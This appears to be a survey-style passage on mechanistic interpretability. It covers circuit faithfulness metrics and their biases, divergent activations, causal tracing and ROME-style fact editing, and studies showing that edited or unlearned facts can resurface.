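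To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, with an average loss of 3.4 points. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, then checked whether faithfulness ranked the better circuit first. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, ranging from 80% to 5% of the available groups of connections. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the search and held-out prompts.

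The large restorations are weak evidence, because any circuit would behave exactly like the full model if every excluded connection carried its intact signal. Restoring 80% therefore leaves little of the original test. The small restorations are more convincing. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the excluded inputs to a single component. The strength of the evidence from the 96 reversals also depends on how easily the same search could overturn a correct ranking.

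The signal that a repair restores may instead carry information the circuit needs but cannot compute. In that case, the signal's source may belong in the circuit, and the repair has revealed an omission error. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals can supply such information, and they suggest that future methods test whether the sources belong in the explanation.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

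Restoration also reversed 49 of the 50 selected misrankings under resampling, even though resampling replaces activations with values from real prompts. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain how real values can combine into activations outside the model's natural range, which they call divergent representations.

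Suppose a model's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disk of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the origin and therefore outside the disk, even though each coordinate value occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues also found in practice that three common techniques, including replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, produce activations that diverge from natural ones.

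Divergence is harmless to a claim about behavior if it doesn't affect later computation. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Changing a value is also harmless if later layers depend only on its sign and the sign stays the same.

Harmful divergence can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network with three hidden units that answers "A" whenever any of them is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. The researchers took the average difference between A and B inputs and added it to two B inputs. Both answers changed to A, but one changed only because the intervention activated the third unit, which no natural input activates. Someone looking only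 at the answers would wrongly conclude that both came from the normal mechanism for A.

Divergence can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same change to a B input makes the network answer A when a separate context signal is below 0.75, but a third answer, C, when the signal is above 0.75. Without this change, the network would not answer C at any signal below 1.

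Someone who only wants to steer the output may not care which route produces it. A dormant effect, however, is collateral damage that tests will miss unless they include the context that triggers it. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless. In an artificial task, they trained interventions to stay closer to natural activations, which cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without losing accuracy. They caution that hidden routes may remain even when divergence is lower.

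The distortion contributed to the misrankings that Geng and colleagues repaired, since undoing part of it changed which circuit scored higher.

### What counts as the better circuit

A weakness of the design is that Geng and colleagues measure Q, which is used to judge which circuit is better, under resampling, so it comes from a distorted context too. The 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling disagree about these circuits, but it shows that zero ablation is wrong only if we accept resampling as the standard. In the resampling column, both scores use the same ablation, so the disagreement must come from the different prompts and from the difference between matching a whole probability distribution and matching an answer.

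Some evidence supports Q. The InterpBench reference circuits, whose mechanisms the researchers know, score between 97.3% and 100%. On the indirect-object task, average Q falls from 99.0% with one connection swapped to 66.2% with 20% swapped and 47.7% with 75% swapped. But the Docstring reference reproduces only 34.0% of the model's answers, and the circuits that Edge-SP found for that task averaged 37.2%, so a departure from that reference may not be an error. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can also match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism.

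The design also cannot show which error caused the harm. In the invented model from the first section, if {A, B} is the reference, replacing B with the spurious component E makes two errors at once, because it omits B and adds E.

| Circuit | Error | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | neither B omitted nor E included | 6 |
| {A} | B omitted | 4 |
| {A, B, E} | E included | 6 |
| {A, E} | both | 4 |

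The full table shows that omitting B caused the whole loss. The rival circuits in Geng and colleagues' study correspond only to the first and last rows. In a real network, the added component might also do harm, because it responds to distorted inputs and passes the result on. Circuits that only omit or only add components would separate the two effects, though the circuits would no longer be equal in size. The study is good evidence that faithfulness can select the wrong circuit, but it doesn't show whether omissions or additions matter more. Geng and colleagues also didn't use the circuits to change a model's behavior.

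### Scoring a method across circuit sizes

Most discovery methods rank components and leave the researcher to decide where to cut the list. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. At each size k they calculate

f(k) = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (model's score − score with everything ablated),

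where the score is a difference between two logits and all ablation uses values from a paired, altered prompt. They summarize the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f(k), and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f(k) and 1, and zero is best.

The two scores treat components that suppress the behavior differently. Leaving these out can raise f above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well and CMD for explaining its whole procedure, including unwanted behavior. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize correct rankings, because a method that correctly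 ranks a strong suppressor highly will include it early, which lowers f and worsens CMD. The conflict may be modest in practice, since *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a combination of several methods that led the benchmark's public ranking on both scores.

Unlike the faithfulness of a single circuit, these areas penalize inclusion errors, because a spurious component takes a place that a real one could have. If the invented model's components are added in the order A, B, C, D, E, the CPR is 0.77. Putting E first lowers it to 0.57, and putting B last lowers it to 0.63. A low score can therefore come from including a spurious component or leaving out a real one, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The areas also give little weight to small circuits, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a short explanation. Since each area is taken over the proportion of connections,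 circuits with up to a tenth of the connections account for only about a tenth of it.

The benchmark includes one model with a known circuit, which allows a rough check. On that model, Mueller and colleagues measured how reliably each method ranked true connections above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. EAP scored 0.73 with altered prompts and 0.78 with mean ablation. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where the benchmark has no known circuit to compare against, altered prompts looked far better, with a CMD of 0.03 against 0.29. Measuring each connection's effect exactly gave the best CMD on that task, 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, below random ranking at 0.44. This comparison is imperfect because the models differ and the exact method used fewer examples. Still, part of the advantage of altered prompts probably comes from using the same ablation for discovery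 and evaluation, as Mueller and colleagues expected.

### Completeness and single prompts

Full completeness would be a stricter test, but it requires checking too many subsets of the circuit. Geng and colleagues' indirect-object circuit has 963 connections, which gives about 10^290 subsets. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) consider completeness the closest existing measure of whether a circuit and the model follow the same algorithm, but they say it is computationally intractable.

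Testing faithfulness on one prompt takes little compute but gives erratic results. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − circuit's effect/model's effect|, where the effect is how far the output moves between an altered prompt and the original. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, and adding connections raised it to around 80. A small circuit can happen to match the model on one prompt while computing something different, and a larger, better circuit may lose that match.

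The division also exaggerates differences on prompts where the model's effect is small. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20. If the effects are 0.80 and 0.60, the gap is still 0.20, but unfaithfulness is 0.25. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, which keeps one tiny denominator from dominating the score. However, errors in opposite directions then cancel. Over these two prompts, both totals are 0.81, so unfaithfulness is 0.

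Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that averaging over similar prompts won't reveal the circuits a model uses for other sentence patterns. GPT-2 small used different circuits for different patterns, and some of these circuits shared almost no connections. When they applied a circuit found on one sentence to a sentence with another pattern, the preference for the intended verb form was −0.224, compared with 0.120 in the full model. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. If they're right, removing a circuit could leave the behavior intact in phrasings the researcher never tested.

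### CircuitKIT's six measurements

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a software library that reports six scores because no single score is reliable.

| Measurement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Patching | Faithfulness when excluded connections carry values from an altered prompt |
| Ablation | Faithfulness when zeros or averages replace the excluded components |
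| Stability | Whether new samples of prompts lead to the same circuit |
| Robustness | Whether the patching score survives rewording and other changes to the prompt |
| Baselines | Whether the circuit beats random and weight-based selections of equal size |
| Generalization | Whether the circuit also works on a related task |

Patching and ablation scores can disagree sharply. Across six models and two tasks, patching scores were all at least 0.91, while ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. A circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the model's refusal signal under patching, but under zero ablation the signal fell below its level for harmless requests. These circuits kept about 70% of the model's components, so a high patching score was not hard to reach.

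Seth and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted the effects of changing a model. They pruned the lowest-ranked 30% of components from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on yes-or-no questions. Across ten ranking methods, those with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). EAP-IG had a strong patching score but kept only 57% of the original accuracy, compared with 99% for the best circuit method and 52% for random removal. Pruning deletes the components an explanation leaves out, so omission errors directly damage the model. Patching can miss these errors because the excluded connections still carry realistic signals. The correlation comes from one model, one task and one run, and its sign changed across tasks in the team's wider tests.

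When the researchers instead stored the lower-ranked components at reduced numerical precision, ablation scores did predict how much accuracy survived (a correlation of 0.73 across nine methods), but patching scores did not do so reliably. In a third experiment, they fine-tuned only the 30% of components that each method ranked highest. Averaged over 16 combinations of method and model, this worked no better than fine-tuning a random 30%. Both approaches left general language ability largely intact, whereas training all the weights damaged it, so the protection came from limiting how much of the model could change.

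## Fact editing at layers where causal tracing does not find the fact

Pruning and fine-tuning, the interventions in CircuitKIT's tests, change large groups of components at once. Fact editing usually changes the weights of only one layer, or a few. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits succeed just as well at layers where the standard localization method does not find the fact, although the obvious way to choose a layer is to find the one that stores the fact.

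### Tracing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for editing them. The paper represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in the city of".

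1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves its activations. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts some of the saved activations back at one token and layer. A rise in the probability of "Seattle" means that these activations carry information about the fact.

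If restoration brought the probability back to 0.40, for example, the tracing effect as a share of the lost probability would be (0.40 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 0.43. One layer's MLP adds little by itself, so researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together, which makes the location somewhat less precise.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store a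 given fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact with ROME

ROME changes W, the second weight matrix of an MLP, which converts the layer's neuron activations into its output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which the neuron activations for a subject are a key k and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. ROME takes three steps to make the model output Paris as the Space Needle's location.

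1. It computes the key k\* by averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token over about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle".
2. It uses gradient descent to find an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise keeps its meaning.
3. It replaces W with

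W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v\*. The edit has rank one because the added matrix is a column multiplied by a row.

The edit can also change the layer's output for other subjects. For another key x, the output moves in the same direction, scaled by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). If C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. Collateral damage therefore depends on how much the keys overlap. The formula does not require the old output Wk\* to have contained "Seattle", because the edit overwrites whatever the layer produced before.

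### 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues selected 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true facts with false answers to insert. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range edited by ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers. The researchers edited the facts at nine of the model's 28 layers and compared the tracing effect at each layer with the rewrite score:

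rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the new answer to the edited prompt. A score of 1 means the model has become certain of the new answer.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should be positive. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

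ROME's average rewrite scores were close to the ceiling, at 99% for layer 6 and above 96% for every tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with scores for paraphrased prompts and neighboring subjects, on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with a second localization method.

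They also asked whether tracing would be more useful for a different kind of edit. The table uses their example, a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

| Editing problem | Prompt | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Normal | Raise the probability of a false answer, "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Raise the probability of the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
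| Fact Erasure | Normal | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Raise the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact Forcing | Noise added to the subject | Raise the probability of "Spain" |

They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning. Only Fact Forcing showed a link between the tracing effect and editing success, and the link was weak. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect explained about 3% more of the variance in editing success than the choice of layer alone, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. Fact Forcing copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. Fact Erasure matters more here because it is closest to unlearning, and tracing did not predict its success any better.

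Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers add to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still see some use in causal tracing, which helped to identify the subject's last token as important. ROME works better on average at that token than at others.

### Later tests of localization

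Part of the problem may be that tracing can place the same fact at different layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14. Two facts are too few to show how common this is. Such variation also cannot fully explain the result for GPT-J, because Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing on the same prompt.

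Causal tracing is a better guide to where edits work when its results are averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares models that generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps with ordinary language models of the same size. In both kinds, tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and edits worked best in roughly the same region. The match was not exact, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by testing edits directly. Tracing seems to show roughly where edits work for facts in general, but not the best layer for editing a particular fact.

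Localizing facts more finely than by layer might help more. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports better edit success than editors based on causal tracing, which often altered similar but unrelated knowledge. The methods differ in more than where they edit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of localization. Precision within a layer might still reduce unintended changes to other knowledge, even if the choice among layers matters little for inserting the answer.

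### A pathway that the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, offer a mechanism for successful edits in the "wrong" layer. They studied patches along a single direction, which replace only one part of an activation with its value from another prompt. If v is a direction of length 1, and h and h′ are the activations on the two prompts, the patched activation is

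h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh) v.

An earlier, longer version by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) uses a network that copies its input to illustrate the problem. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. Only h₃ passes the input to the output. The unit h₁ is disconnected, since it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and h₂ is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always 0.

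Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with the input 5.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| only the part along (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces the right output without changing h₃. The two inputs differ along the mixed direction only because h₁ differs, but moving the activation along that direction also adds 2 to h₂. Since h₂ has an output weight of 2, this adds the missing 4 to the output. Replacing both h₁ and h₂ completely has no effect, because h₂ then stays at 0, as it would on any real input.

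Real MLPs have many directions available for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, an MLP converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so the activations can vary along at least 2,304 independent directions without changing the layer's output. These directions span the nullspace of the output matrix.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. For each pair, they trained a direction so that patching from one prompt ("The Colosseum is in") into the other ("The Eiffel Tower is in") would change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The patches could change the answer, but not after they removed the part of the direction in the nullspace. Replacing the layer's entire activation also had almost no effect, just as replacing both h₁ and h₂ had no effect in the small network.

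### From a patch to a rank-one edit

Changing an activation along one direction is closely related to a rank-one edit. If an intervention replaces h with h − (vᵀh)v, where v may have any length, the MLP's output becomes

W(h − (vᵀh)v) = (W − Wvvᵀ)h.

The same change results from leaving the activation alone and adding the rank-one matrix −Wvvᵀ to the weights.

Makelov and colleagues computed the activation change that best approximated each of a set of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, the activation changes and the edits were very similar. When they removed the nullspace part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The edits therefore depended on activity that identified the subject but had no effect on the layer's output before the edit, and they worked by connecting that activity to a new answer.

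An edit can work at a layer if the layer's neurons respond distinctively to the subject and later layers can use its output, whether or not the layer stored the old answer. This fits the results for GPT-J. It may also explain why ROME did worse at the last layer, where no later attention head can carry a change from the subject to the end of the prompt.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that a patch of this kind reveals a fact about the network's geometry, not an illusion. They apply the nullspace test to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. When they remove the nullspace part of its direction, the patch moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is only 20% of its original effect. The test would therefore reject a correct explanation.

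That 20% depends on how they apply the test. Removing the nullspace part leaves a direction shorter than 1, and rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the full change to 5. The same is true of the mixed direction, because the network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same line once the nullspace part is gone. In this example, the test does not distinguish the normal route from the dormant one with or without rescaling, which partly supports the objection.

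Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return one particular answer. Such a direction is weak evidence of how the model represents facts in general. This is a smaller problem for editing, because ROME also builds each edit to produce one particular answer.

### Neither an omission nor an inclusion error

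The dormant pathway fits neither definition of an error. An explanation of the small network that leaves out h₂ is correct, because the output does not depend on h₂ for any input. Unlike the backup G in the invented model, which takes over when A is removed, h₂ stays at 0 when h₃ is removed. The output is then 0, so a completeness test that removes h₃ would find no gap.

Using h₂ for an edit isn't an inclusion error either, because someone can edit it without believing that it produces the original behavior. They would make that error if they took the edit's success as proof that the edited layer had stored the fact. Hase and colleagues warn against this inference. Their warning matters because researchers often test a localization by editing the place it identifies.

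The explanation does omit something if the small network is described differently. The direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) contributes +x to the output and the direction (1/√2, −1/√2, 0) contributes −x. On this description, both directions are active and their contributions always cancel, until the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common in real models. In a test on the indirect-object task, they could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that the direction depended little on what that layer had learned.

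An edit can successfully insert a new answer even if the explanation it relies on omits the layers that store the old fact. The omission may matter more if the edit is supposed to remove the old answer.

### Old answers that return

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested whether the old fact disappears after an edit. In their example, they used ROME to change Llama 3 8B's completion of "The President of the United States is" from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model gave the new answer to that prompt, but it gave the old one when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first. They call this superficial editing.

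They placed three kinds of text before the edited prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, repetitions of the old answer, and a question containing the whole old fact. The table gives their results for seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B, with facts from CounterFact. MEND trains a separate network to produce weight changes, and PMET, r-ROME and AlphaEdit are later methods related to ROME. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt, and locality is how well the edit preserves unrelated facts. Both were measured on the set of facts used with the Wikipedia summaries.

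| Method | Efficacy | Locality | Old answer after summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 98.3% | 47.6% | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 100% | 85.1% | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 86.1% | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 94.9% | 90.0% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| r-ROME | 96.6% | 86.8% | 55.0% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
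| AlphaEdit | 100% | 89.0% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues built the dataset from cases that met their definition of superficial editing, so its prompts are deliberately difficult. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often edits fail in ordinary use. The old answer returned least often after edits with fine-tuning and MEND, for every kind of text, but these methods also did the most damage to unrelated facts. PMET and AlphaEdit did the least damage to unrelated facts, but the old answer returned most often after their edits in two of the three tests. With only seven methods, this is weak evidence of a trade-off, but it is what we might expect if a narrower edit leaves more of the routes to the old answer in place.

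### Attention heads that bring back the old answer

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues copied activations from runs with the added text into runs without it. Copying activations from the earlier layers at the subject's last token weakened the new answer but did little to strengthen the old one. Copying activations from the later layers at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one.

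The researchers then looked for attention heads whose output, converted directly into word probabilities, gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. They set those heads' outputs to zero while the model processed the added text and the prompt. In Llama 3 8B after a ROME edit, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The probabilities changed in the same directions in two Qwen models of different sizes and after MEMIT edits. But in all six combinations of model and editing method, the old answer remained more probable on average than the new one, so these heads account for only part of its return.

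They also divided each head's output matrix into separate directions and removed the 5% of directions most responsible for the old answer. This lowered the old answer's average probability from 61.4% to 52.8% in the ROME-edited Llama model. In Llama 3.2 3B models that had supposedly unlearned information, a similar removal lowered the original answer's probability from 54.0% to 35.1%.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the later heads carry the original knowledge. These heads may instead copy the old answer from the added text, much as the name movers copy names in the indirect-object task. All three kinds of text introduce the old answer, so either memory or copying could explain its return. Adding text about a third person would help distinguish the two. If the model named that person just as often, copying would be the better explanation. An effect specific to the old answer would suggest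 stored knowledge.

Under either explanation, an account limited to the edited MLP layers leaves out a route that can still produce the old answer. But if the heads are only copying, the account fails to describe how the model handles the added text, and searching for more places that store the fact would not fix that.

### What success on the edited prompt leaves out

The rewrite score does not distinguish an edit that replaces the old answer from one that only outweighs it. Suppose an edit adds 5 to the logit of "Paris" while the untouched heads add 2 to the logit of "Seattle". If the logits are otherwise equal, "Paris" is ahead by 3. If text added to the prompt reduces the edit's contribution to 3 and raises the heads' contribution to 4, "Seattle" is ahead by 1. The rewrite score, measured without that text, would still indicate a successful edit.

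This also limits what we can conclude about localization from the GPT-J result. Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict success on edited prompts or their paraphrases, but they did not test whether old answers return. Tracing might still help predict which edits still work when text is added, or it might help more to distinguish the layers that look up a fact from those that read it out.

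An edit can also succeed on the exact prompt but fail on reworded versions. In Xie and colleagues' tests of adding repeated old answers to prompts, MEND succeeded on 100% of the exact prompts but only 51.0% of the reworded ones, even without the added text. ROME succeeded on 97.5% of the reworded prompts.

Tests that use short answers can also miss failures. Park and Jo found that about 98% of the answers in CounterFact are a single token for both LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, and Llama 3, an autoregressive one. Edits worked about equally well in both kinds of model for single-token answers, but much worse in the diffusion models for longer ones. For example, to change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", the original method optimizes the edit while both words are masked. During generation, the model may fill in one word first and then have to predict the other, and the edit was not optimized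 for that partly filled state. Including these intermediate states in the optimization restored much of the lost performance without moving the edit to another layer.

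## Editing where a fact is looked up or where it is read out

After an edit, a model can give the new answer to one prompt and still give the old answer to another. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether this depends on which components are edited. Edits to the layers that look up a fact were more robust to new prompt formats and further training than edits to components that standard methods select for their effect on the output.

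### The two stages of recall

A language model completes the prompt "Fact: Walter Payton plays the sport of" in two stages. In the lookup stage, MLPs in the early layers add the athlete's attributes, including his sport, to the vector at his name. In the extraction stage, later attention heads and MLPs bring the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word.

Guo and colleagues expected output-based methods to favor the extraction stage. Extraction components act directly on the answer and are used for many facts, while each lookup layer contributes a little and affects the answer only through later components. An explanation that favors extraction would omit the lookup layers and list shared components instead. After an edit based on such an explanation, the athlete's vector would still contain the old sport, and a prompt in another format might extract that sport through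 a path the edit did not change.

### How the researchers chose the lookup layers

The study covers two sets of facts in three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. One set lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They defined the lookup stage as the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the model represented the sport, but the researchers left them out because such heads could have other roles. Their explanation may therefore contain an omission error.

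The answers in the other set, CounterFact, are too varied for such probes, so the researchers used path patching, which changes the signal along a single route between components. They first identified the components with a large direct effect on the gap between the correct and an incorrect answer, and called these the extraction mechanism. They then looked for MLPs that affected the gap through that mechanism, and found 11 lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B (3–5, 7–10 and 14–17). Like output-based methods, this method scores components by their effect on the answer. It differs mainly in counting only the part of the effect that passes through extraction.

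### What the output-based methods select

Guo and colleagues compared the lookup layers with the weights selected by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation that uses gradients. Each method could select as many weights as the lookup layers contain.

For 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup layers, the equivalent of one layer out of 11. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively. Since the budgets were equal, roughly a third of each selection must have been outside both stages. Some of those components may be spurious, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

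Guo and colleagues also trained masks that set about 6 million weights to zero. The mask for attribution patching removed 0.14% of all extraction MLP weights and 0.12% of all lookup weights, which they take as a sign that the method targets extraction. But the mask could reach only 9% of the lookup weights. It removed 1.3% of those, compared with 0.24% of the extraction MLP weights it could reach. Training apparently relied heavily on the lookup stage where it was allowed to, so the problem seems to lie in which weights attribution patching selected for the mask.

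### Editing with equal budgets

For each selection, the researchers fine-tuned only the selected weights, using the loss

L = λ₁L(new answer) + λ₂L(other facts) + λ₃L(ordinary text).

The first term trains the model to give the new answer, and the other two discourage unintended damage. Two baselines used random components and random MLPs with the same budget, and two larger ones used all MLPs and the whole model.

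Guo and colleagues tested robustness mainly by asking the model about the edited fact in a different form, as a multiple-choice question. The table gives results from the study's first version, in which they edited 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B. Lower is better in the columns for the old answer.

| Components trained | Extraction MLP weights covered | Lookup weights covered | Old answer, multiple choice | Old answer, paraphrase | Other facts kept |
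|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 60% | 9% | 94.4% | 28.6% | 97.4% |
| Causal tracing | 30% | 36% | 48.1% | 3.2% | 97.3% |
| Lookup layers | 0% | 100% | 29.5% | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| All MLPs | 100% | 100% | 39.0% | 8.3% | 92.7% |
| Whole model | 100% | 100% | 41.1% | 10.4% | 92.0% |

All five kinds of edit reduced the old answer to 0% on the original prompts, so the usual measure of success did not distinguish between them. In the multiple-choice test, the old answer came back less often when the selection covered more of the lookup stage. This is evidence that omission errors let old answers survive, but the test doesn't isolate omission, because with a fixed budget, leaving out a lookup layer makes room for something else.

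The comparison between the lookup layers and all MLPs comes closer to isolating the effect of adding components, since both selections contain every lookup layer. Adding the other 31 MLP layers raised the share of old answers by about 10 points and lowered retention of other facts by about 4. Only 16 facts were edited, so the rise in old answers amounts to one or two facts, compared with about ten for the gap between attribution patching and the lookup layers. The retention figures are more reliable because they come from many more facts. But the added layers include shared extraction components as well as possibly spurious ones, and training more weights could do damage regardless of what those weights do.

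Changing the extraction components did no visible harm to other facts. Editing the output-based selections preserved slightly more of them than editing the lookup layers did, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, differed by no more than 0.1 points. Editing shared components might have caused more damage if the loss function had not rewarded the model for keeping other facts of the same kind. Averaged over all three models, however, edits outside the lookup layers spread the new answer to neighboring facts slightly more often than edits within them.

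### Athletes, and edits to a whole sport

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they edited Gemma-7B to change the sport of 16 athletes to golf. In multiple-choice questions, the model still gave the original sport 94.5% of the time after edits guided by causal tracing, 89.5% after edits guided by attribution patching and 10.8% after edits to the lookup layers. Part of the difference arises because the first two kinds of edit did not fully work even on the original prompt, where the model still gave the original sport 58.6% and 44.7% of the time.

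The same model's results for unlearning all the basketball players are easier to interpret. Training the components selected by attribution patching removed every correct answer on the original prompt but left 76.7% in the multiple-choice test. Training the lookup layers left 11.0%, and training all MLPs left 27.9%.

The first version of the paper used one learning rate for every method. In the later version, which covers three models, Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for edits to the lookup layers, edits guided by causal tracing and edits to the whole model. All the methods then did about equally well on the original prompts. For edits to 16 or 64 athletes, though, editing the lookup layers still made the model choose the new sport in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than the other main methods did.

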